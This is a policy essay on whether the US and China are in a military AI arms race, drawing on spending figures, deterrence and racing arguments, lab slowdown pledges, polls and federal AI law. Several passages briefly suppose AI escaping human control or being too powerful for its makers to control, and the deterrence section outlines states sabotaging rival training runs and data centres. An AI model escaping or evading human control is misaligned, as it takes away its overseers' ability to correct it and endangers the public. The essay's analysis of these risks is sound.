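People use "AI arms race" for three contests. Armed forces are buying AI for war, companies are competing to build the best frontier models, and the United States is trying to keep advanced chips from China, which is learning to make its own. Only the first is directly about arms. By the tests scholars use, the United States and China were close to an arms race in military AI at the end of 2026 but probably not yet in one, mainly because Congress had not approved most of the AI funding the Pentagon wanted.

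### What counts as an arms race

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, resulting from conflicting aims or mutual fear. He distinguished races in quantity, in which each side adds more weapons, from races in quality, in which each replaces its weapons with better ones. He thought races in quality were less likely to end in war, partly because their cost does not have to keep rising.

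In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray set four conditions for an arms race. The parties must know that they are adversaries, design their forces with each other in mind, compete in the quantity or quality of their arms, and increase or improve them rapidly. Gray did not put a number on "rapidly", but in 1979 Michael Wallace did. He took 4% to 5% a year after inflation as normal growth in military spending, and more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%, as growth in an arms race. The growth also had to come from the rivalry, not from domestic causes. In 1983 Paul Diehl used a lower threshold of 8% a year on both sides for three years.

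In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied Wallace's test to AI. He accepted that the United States and China were rivals of comparable strength whose policies affected each other, but found the spending far too small for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", which would be won by the armed forces whose culture was best at taking up the technology.

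Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, made a more basic objection in 2019, when she wrote that the arms-race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so on this view the label would be wrong however much governments spent. Roff is right about AI as a whole, but weapons built with general-purpose technologies are still arms. The battleships of the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 depended on steel and steam turbines, and a government that buys 100,000 drones with targeting software is likewise buying arms.

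Scharre's spending test can also miss a rapid rise in AI spending, because it measures the whole defence budget. Suppose AI takes 1% of a budget and doubles every year, while all other spending stays flat. The total would grow by only 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, 4% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Annual growth would not pass 10% until the fifth year, when AI would take about a quarter of the budget. Huntington's idea of a race in quality fits such a case better than Wallace's threshold.

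Scharre worried that the competition would push armed forces to automate more and more to keep up with one another's speed, and to field systems before testing them properly. His example of inadequate testing was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from deadlines, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advised governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race", since the phrase could encourage others to take the same shortcuts. In a memo of January 2026, Hegseth used the phrase and told officials to remove obstacles in testing.

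### The American request for 2027

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, 44% more than for the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The request included $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" and $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. This would have increased the group's budget about 240-fold, from $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this appeared to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

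That multiple exaggerates the build-up, because the group was new and other offices had been buying drones for years. A fairer comparison is ExecutiveGov's report that the Pentagon wanted more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times the 2026 level. Tripling in a year is still far above any scholar's threshold for an arms race, although much of the money would go on airframes, motors and explosives rather than AI.

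Of the $84.1 billion requested for the autonomous warfare group and the AI arsenal, $83.1 billion, or 99%, depended on a separate bill. The Pentagon had asked Congress to provide $350 billion of its total request, including this money, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). December's defence policy bill also leaves the money out (Carter's *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (2026)). Democrats take over the House in January, so a bill on that scale looks unlikely.

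The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets out an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group in the regular budget. With the $1 billion the Pentagon had requested there, the group would get about 18 times its 2026 funding, but only 7% of what it asked for. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to withhold some of the group's money until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports. It also proposed a new command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

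These decisions determine whether the United States passes Wallace's test. If inflation is 3%, the full request would have raised defence spending by about 40% in real terms. Without the $350 billion, the rise is about 9% before inflation and 6% after it, which is between normal growth and an arms race. But spending was already high in 2026, when the Pentagon was spending most of a one-off $152 billion from a law passed in 2025, so growth over two years has been faster than 6% a year.

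Congress was not trying to avoid a race when it turned the money down. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee objected to "one-time infusions of cash" and called for steady increases in the same areas, including drones. It also moved into the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the Pentagon had requested as one-time funding.

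### How much China spends

China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, the same rate as in each of the previous two years. Prices in China were hardly rising, so the real increase was about 7%. That is above Wallace's normal range but below the thresholds that he and Diehl set for an arms race.

The announced budget leaves out some military spending, and the Pentagon estimated that the true total in 2024 was 40% to 90% higher. If the hidden part grows as fast as the announced part, the announced budget understates total spending but not its growth rate. Outsiders cannot check whether the two grow at the same rate, and AI is the kind of spending that a government could put in a civilian research budget.

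Estimates for military AI alone are much weaker. In 2021 researchers at CSET studied 343 public contracts and estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This is not directly comparable with the $5 billion for the Pentagon in 2020, because the Chinese figure covers purchases of equipment and the American one covers research. The Chinese estimate also leaves out secret contracts and rests on records from 2020. Without a second estimate made the same way, nobody can say how fast Chinese spending on military AI is growing, and that growth rate is the most important number for judging the race.

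### Europe, Russia and the question of who is reacting to whom

The table compares growth rates for the main powers. The German and Russian figures are SIPRI's estimates after inflation, and the others are before inflation.

| State | Spending covered | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whole defence request, 2027 | 44% |
| United States | The same request without the one-off money | About 9% |
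| United States | Drones and counter-drone weapons, as requested for 2027 | About 200% |
| China | Announced defence budget, 2025 | 7.2% |
| Germany | All military spending, 2024 | 28% |
| Russia | All military spending, 2024 | 38% |

Germany and Russia easily pass Wallace's test on speed, but AI accounts for little of the growth in their military spending. Russia was paying for its war in Ukraine, and Germany responded to the invasion by rebuilding an army it had neglected for decades. Europe has AI weapons programmes, but they are small compared with the American request. The German company Helsing announced in 2025 that it would build 6,000 AI-guided attack drones for Ukraine, and Britain's planned spending on autonomous systems up to 2030 is less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested for drones in one year.

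Russia and Ukraine show the clearest pattern of action and reaction in military AI. Jamming led to drones that steer themselves, and those drones led to new defences. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for targets using an American-designed AI chip. Huntington's definition of an arms race excludes this contest because the two countries are at war. The exclusion makes sense because armies at war build weapons as fast as they can, whether or not a race came first.

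The evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other is mixed. The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China, and its successor is the autonomous warfare group (Defense One (2026)). That fits Gray's condition that each side design its forces with the other in mind. The analyst Elsa Kania found in 2017 that American plans had influenced early Chinese military thinking about AI.

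The 2027 request is harder to attribute to China. The Pentagon made it in April 2026, after four years of drone warfare in Ukraine and a few weeks into the war with Iran. The Senate appropriators cited China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with lessons from recent battlefields. Rogers wanted any extra money to cover the budget shortfall from operations in Venezuela and Iran. China was part of the motive, but the Pentagon would probably have wanted many more drones in 2026 even if China had bought none.

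China's defence spending shows little sign of sudden reactions to events. Beijing announced increases of between 6.6% and 7.5% every year from 2019 to 2025, through the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the American chip controls. A government in an arms race would be expected to raise spending faster when its rival did. But Beijing could have moved money from tanks to AI without changing the total, and outsiders would see very little of that.

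The United States and China therefore meet Gray's conditions on rivalry and on competing in quality, and partly meet his condition on designing forces with each other in mind. On speed, the available figures for total spending are below the threshold, and those for AI are too poor to show whether it is met. The public figures are not enough to establish whether there is an arms race.

### Frontier models and chips

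Companies building frontier models are racing, but mostly against other companies in the same country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, revenue and researchers. CEPA points out that the leading firms are not building weapons and that revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead. It also warns that AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter for strategic advantage, that people can select figures to support almost any story about which country is winning.

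This commercial race contributes to the military one when armed forces buy the models it produces, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But one race can speed up while the other slows. A company could slow its work on new models while the Pentagon bought more of its existing ones, and most attack drones do not need a frontier model.

The contest over chips looks more like a conflict between states, because governments decide who may sell what. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and China responded by putting more money into making its own. A commentary reproduced by Longterm Wiki argues that the controls backfired because of this investment. The exchange resembles the action and reaction of an arms race, but chips are an industrial input with mostly civilian uses.

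American policy has not been consistent either. President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a 25% fee (Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). This is some evidence against an arms race, since a government that believed it was in a desperate one would be unlikely to sell its rival such chips. It is not conclusive, because rivals have traded during arms races before. At the start of Britain's naval race with Germany, British battleships carried armour made by a process licensed from Krupp, the German steelmaker. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* expected a push for tighter controls after David Sacks, who had argued for loosening them, left his job as the president's AI adviser.

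### The case for getting far ahead first

Some people who want an agreement with China, the best-known being Dario Amodei of Anthropic, think the United States should first build a large lead. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and build powerful AI quickly, then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

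An American lead would give China a reason to bargain, since delay would leave it further behind, and would allow time for safety work. In the November essay Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and he has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that finished two such models in a year would lose at most four to six months. American companies with a one-year lead could wait that long and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead they would fall behind within the year if Chinese companies did not wait.

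Export controls would prolong the lead, and Amodei considers them far more important than the state laws that the White House blames for slowing the industry. In a statement for Anthropic, he argued that the real risk to American leadership was filling Chinese data centres with American chips. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer of those chips, though it says it has given up revenue by refusing to serve firms under Chinese control.

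Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He adds that if AI were powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

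The most damaging question is how China would react. A lead large enough to force China to negotiate would also frighten it, and it might hide its programmes or attack before the gap grew. A country that has just won a decisive advantage also has less reason to share it. For the plan to work, Beijing would have to believe a promise that Washington could break once it had won.

### Deterrence by sabotage

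Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they fear that a lead would provoke an attack. The project would need enormous data centres that China could easily see, and they expect China would sabotage them before letting the United States gain permanent dominance.

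Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that suspects a rival of trying for dominance can begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then attack the power or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb them. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They want governments to make the threat explicit and keep it limited, for example by building data centres away from cities. They also want governments to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and to compete in ordinary ways, such as building more drones and making more chips at home.

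Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, and a data centre that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a model for weapons. Critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, have objected that the scheme could encourage the attacks it is meant to prevent.

Suppose a government suspects that a rival's AI project would make the rival dominant. It puts the harm from that dominance at 100 and the harm from attacking the project, including retaliation, at 20. If the suspicion is correct, an attack with a 50% chance of working prevents 50 units of harm on average. The government would therefore gain by attacking once it was more than 40% sure, because 40% of 50 is 20. At that threshold, six out of ten attacks would hit a harmless project. Inspections could reduce such mistakes, and the paper favours more transparency,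 but states that allowed inspections could probably also agree on limits directly.

The proposal is more useful as a warning to anyone planning to rush to superintelligence than as a stable arrangement. It accounts for China's likely reaction, which the argument for gaining a lead first mostly does not.

### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* appeared in January 2025, about two months before *Superintelligence Strategy*. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote it in reply to people who wanted the United States to race. They accept their opponents' main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect themselves, but argue that these are reasons not to race.

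If superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, a rival about to lose the race to build it would have a strong reason to start a war first. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also be very hard for its makers to control, and racing would leave them less time to learn how. If they did control it, the few people in charge would hold more power than any constitution was designed to restrain, so the United States might win the race against China but lose its democracy.

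Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust problem, like Jervis's stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Invented payoffs for one state illustrate the difference.

| The state's choice | If its rival stops | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning alone is the best outcome | 4 | 1 |
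| Race, when winning alone is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

When winning alone is worth 4, racing is always the better choice, however much the state trusts its rival to stop. When winning alone is worth only 2, the state should stop if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will stop too. Verification can supply that confidence, so it matters much more in the second case. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that going fast may not be good even for a purely selfish racer.

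The argument applies to superintelligence and has much less force for ordinary military AI. A navy that fits better software to its missile defences benefits whether or not its rival does the same, and runs little risk of losing control of its own country. The argument also holds only if leaders believe winning is dangerous. Amodei partly believes this, but still thinks an authoritarian victory would be worse.

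### The companies' calls to slow down

Until 2026 AI companies mostly cited China as a reason to go faster. That changed as their models began to do more of the work of building new ones. In June Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for a way to let developers and governments slow or pause development together (Quartz). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune (2026)). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By September Pachocki was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*).

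Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Competitors that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that his company would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, to start work.

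President Trump answered in terms of a race, telling reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was "leading by a lot". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. Vice-President Vance acknowledged the risks but found it strange that so many companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)). His suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors can.

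The administration's actions have been less dismissive than the president's words. In the accord it published on 29 September, the administration advocated measures similar to Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. It also set up the incident channel with China, but neither measure limits how fast anyone builds AI.

On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and said these limits could rise as safety measures improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing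 Too Fast*). Anthropic's 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The gap is what one would expect if Anthropic feared that its competitors would not wait.

According to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's June proposal would need both American and Chinese participation, with effective verification. No Chinese company has made a comparable public commitment. Even a successful slowdown among companies would be little evidence of a slowdown in military drones, since a government can keep buying weapons while its country's AI laboratories pause.

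### Signs that a race was easing

Whether a falling budget is a sign that an arms race is easing depends on why it fell. Germany slowed its battleship building after 1912 because it needed money for its army, and war came two years later. The US Congress's failure to fund the 2027 request in full is similarly weak evidence, because many members wanted to fund the same drones through a different bill. The evidence would be stronger if American and Chinese defence spending both grew by less than 5% a year for several years, or if one side cancelled a programme aimed at the other and the other then cancelled something in return.

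How carefully armed forces test AI would be a better early sign of whether they are racing than how much they spend. If the Pentagon gave up its aim of deploying new commercial models within 30 days, staffed the offices that check them and published failure rates, its leaders would be acting as if they had time to test. China could send the same signal by publishing its procedures for testing military AI. Both governments could also turn the Shenzhen understanding into written rules that their officers had to follow.

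Anthropic's delay will be stronger evidence that the race is easing if the company keeps to it after a competitor releases a better model, and if OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period of its own. Relaxing chip controls would also be a sign of easing if China gave inspectors access to its data centres in return. Selling the same chips for a 25% fee shows only that Washington put revenue ahead of its concerns about the buyer.

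## Whether security concerns have displaced civilian ones: counts, experiments and budgets

The evidence on whether security has crowded out civilian concerns comes from survey experiments, opinion polls, counts of laws and public spending, and most of it is American. It is more direct than evidence about the state of the arms race, because a country can build up arms quickly and still protect its citizens from biased software. Defence accounts for most of the AI provisions Congress has passed and almost all the value of federal AI contracts. But civilian agencies' AI contracts have also grown, and the public has become more worried about jobs.

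### An experiment on distraction

Critics of AI companies have long argued that dramatic dangers, usually existential risk, distract people from everyday ones. Existential risk is the possibility that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

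Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the last saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to content, not tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause each kind of harm, or how likely the harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

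The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
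| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for this. The results marked "uncertain" did not pass after the correction. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the corrected threshold. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, so the drop may well have been chance. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people more worried about immediate harms as well.

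This is only indirect evidence about defence, because the experiments were not designed to study news about armies or foreign rivals. A politician who warns that China may win the AI race is often asking people to give something up, such as a privacy rule. People might agree and still be just as worried about privacy, so asking how worried they are would not show that they had agreed.

Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk's theory is about arenas with limited room for issues. A closer test would show some people news about Chinese military AI and others news about an unrelated subject, then ask everyone to divide ten days of hearings between weapons, hiring software and other topics. If the first group gave hiring software fewer days than the second, the security news would have displaced it. The result would be even more useful if the participants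 were the legislative staff who plan real hearings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but says they do not settle the question for institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

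Evidence that two agendas changed at the same time can also mislead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, and so distracted from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then led more people to worry about existential risk. ChatGPT could similarly have made both generals and privacy regulators more interested in AI, without either group affecting the other.

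Counts of topics in politics and the news do not yet show whether security concerns have displaced civilian ones. CSET's figures on press coverage end in 2020, before ChatGPT and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, 21% more than in 2023. That makes displacement less likely, because legislators discussed AI more overall, but the total does not separate military from civilian AI. If military AI accounted for all the growth, the number of civilian mentions would not have changed. Testing for displacement would require sorting each country's mentions by subject and checking whether civilian ones grew more slowly where military ones grew fastest.

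### What Americans feared in 2026

More Americans worried about jobs as military AI spread, the opposite of what we would expect if security news were driving out civilian worries. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March, about three weeks into the war with Iran. Seventy per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* found a similar 71% in June 2026, up from 64% in 2024. In the same survey, a majority of adults under 30 were for the first time more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)).

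Two other polls asked about AI's effects in several areas. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two rounds and asked whether the effects over ten years would be positive or negative. A Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

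| Subject | Annenberg: negative | Annenberg: positive | Fox News: hurts | Fox News: helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 69% | 6% | 63% | 13% |
| Jobs | 58% | 12% | 56% | 21% |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | 42% | 27% |
| Competition with China (Annenberg) or with other countries (Fox News) | 43% | 5% | 32% | 38% |

The polls agree closely on privacy and jobs but hardly at all on foreign competition. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Fox News asked about American competitiveness, so "helps" clearly meant that the country would do better. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on "U.S. competition with China", so someone could answer "negative" because they expected AI to make the rivalry more dangerous, even if they also expected the United States to win. Another 30% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure. People can therefore cite these polls as evidence either that voters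 welcome the race or that they dread it.

The public also worries about security. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The 52% could include people who fear terrorists and people who fear their own government. In the March poll, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it, while opinion on military surveillance was almost evenly split. In October, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

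Polling evidence suggests that public worry about both security and civilian issues has grown, rather than that security worries have displaced civilian ones. But a poll measures concern only about the issues the pollster mentions, and someone who calls privacy a serious problem when asked may never think about it when voting. An open question, such as "What worries you most about AI?", would make people choose. If pollsters asked it every year in countries with strong and weak security agendas, they could see whether war and rivalry change the answers.

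### AI provisions in federal law

Public worry about AI has led to little federal regulation, and the laws Congress did pass were mostly about other subjects. In the summer, Annenberg found that 68% of adults and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The best count comes from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies that CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains. Because many AI rules are short parts of very long laws, AGORA treats each distinct section on AI as a separate document. The Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found 147 such documents in laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. About three-quarters of them (111) came from the annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the Pentagon and approve its programmes. The other 36 came from 19 laws, some mainly about AI and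 others about subjects such as energy conservation or airports.

The most common area of use was the military and public safety, a category that includes disaster response and so is broader than weapons. In a second article, the Emerging Technology Observatory sorted the same provisions by the risks and harms they address. Security was the most common risk, followed by reliability and safety. Violations of rights and liberties were among the three most common harms, but the provisions addressing them mostly dealt with online harms such as deepfakes and the theft of personal data. One ordered a study of how criminals and others exploit the personal information of service members and their families. None of the observatory's examples concerned hiring or lending.

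Few of the provisions imposed strict requirements. Most ordered studies or assessments of systems, supported research, or brought officials and companies together. Congress was mostly trying to understand AI and encourage its use, largely through defence law, rather than writing tough rules for the army while ignoring civilians.

These counts need some care because each document counts once, whether it is a pilot scheme to manage aircraft refuelling or a section that affects every federal agency. Counts also vary by source. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* finds 37 AI-related sections in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, while Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen such provisions in the same law.

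### Why AI law travels in the defence act

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has taken place in defence authorisation acts. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Most other bills die without a final vote, so members try to attach their proposals to the defence act, which will almost certainly pass. The 2026 act runs to 1,259 pages and also covers the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

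Some provisions of US defence acts are civilian. The defence act for 2021 included the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research and supplies a widely used legal definition of AI (Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). The defence act for 2023 included the Advancing American AI Act, which requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI and manage the risks, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. Both might have failed as separate bills, and if so, the defence acts helped the civilian agenda. Counting every section of a defence act as a win for the Pentagon would therefore overstate how far security concerns have displaced civilian ones.

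But the defence act suits some civilian rules much better than others. The armed services committees write the first drafts, and their members know more about defence than about employment law. Negotiators later often drop provisions that might lose the bill votes. MeriTalk reports that they dropped a proposal to override state AI laws for this reason in 2025. They would probably also drop a strict rule on private employers' hiring software. The civilian provisions that survive tend to be about research or the government's own use of AI, which few members of Congress oppose.

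The act can also include safeguards for military AI. Three sections of the 2026 act show how much these safeguards can require and what their limits are.

- Section 1061 gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why.
- Section 6602 tells each intelligence agency to track the fairness, safety and lawfulness of its AI systems, among other qualities.
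- Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles".

The last of these shows how slowly such safeguards can arrive. The assessment method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A targeting model used by 40 officers could therefore escape the assessment required for a program that helps thousands of clerks write emails.

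Congress has passed civilian rules outside the defence act when hardly anyone objected. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Security business evidently left Congress some time for civilian rules, and much of what failed did so because legislators disagreed about the rules themselves.

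State legislatures offer a rough comparison because they deal with almost no defence issues. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that they enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills (12%) in 2025, and that only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. Most AI bills therefore fail even where defence does not compete for legislators' attention. But 26 laws in one year is far more than Congress has passed, which shows that American politicians can pass such rules.

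AGORA shows that federal AI law is heavily concentrated on defence, but it does not show whether security concerns displaced civilian ones. Its analysis of Congress starts in 2020, when the security agenda was already large, and covers only provisions that became law. To test for displacement, researchers would need to add the bills that failed. They could then compare similar civilian proposals, some offered as parts of the defence act and some as separate bills, and see whether fewer of either kind passed in years when Congress spent more time on military AI. Collecting enough cases would take a long time because there is only one defence act a year.

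### Who buys AI for the US government

Defence dominates federal spending on AI even more than it dominates federal law. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) searches for federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI and compares new ones with those in an earlier study. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) repeats the search for contracts up to March 2026. The periods differ in length, so the figures do not give annual growth rates.

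| | 2022 study | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential value, Pentagon | $269 million | $4.32 billion | $90.7 billion |
| Potential value, all other agencies | $86 million | $238 million | About $1.1 billion |
| Pentagon's share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |
| Money committed, all agencies | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |

The value of civilian agencies' contracts grew more than tenfold, but defence contracts grew so much faster that the civilian share fell from 24% to about 1%. Between the last two studies, the potential value of AI contracts rose from $27 million to $138 million at the Department of Health and Human Services but fell from $47 million to $45 million at NASA.

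The Pentagon's share is also less certain than it looks, because "potential value" is the most that a contract allows an agency to spend, and the Pentagon may never spend most of it. The 2024 study included 226 new contracts with a limit of $15 million each and 25 with a limit of $30 million each. Together they could be worth $4.1 billion, about nine-tenths of the total, but the government had not yet committed any money to them. In the 2026 study, the money committed came to 8% of the potential value.

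A search for the words "artificial intelligence" can also miss a drone contract that refers only to autonomy, or a hospital system that happens to contain AI. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, found $5.6 billion in federal AI commitments over the three years and growth of only 6%. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* put the Pentagon's request for AI-related programmes at $20.9 billion, almost the same as the year before. Depending on the definition, defence spending on AI was either growing very fast or nearly flat in the middle of the decade. The request for 2027 was a very large increase by any definition, although Congress refused most of it.

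Contracts are a poor measure of the civilian agenda. When a welfare office buys software to detect fraud, the purchase counts as civilian AI spending, but it may create the problem that campaigners complain about. Spending on safeguards, such as testing that software for errors that disadvantage particular groups, would be a better measure, but no official budget reports it.

### Civilian research budgets

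Public funding for civilian AI research grew while defence interest was rising. According to the AI Index, American agencies outside defence spent about $560 million on AI research in 2018 and $1.7 billion in 2022. The 2022 figure was still far below the $32 billion a year that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended reaching by 2026.

Defence increases can even help civilian research, because of how Congress negotiates budgets. For much of the 2010s, the law set separate limits on defence and other spending. Republicans who wanted more for defence needed Democratic votes to raise the limit, and Democrats usually asked for more civilian spending in return. Displacement is more likely when one party can pass defence money alone, as Republicans did in 2025 with the one-off $152 billion for the Pentagon. Comparing civilian AI research budgets under the two procedures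 would be a better test of displacement than the Pentagon's share of contracts.

In 2025 the Trump administration also asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of computer science, by more than half. The proposal is hard to attribute to competition from military AI, because the administration wanted to cut science generally while protecting the foundation's AI research. Congress rejected most of the reduction.

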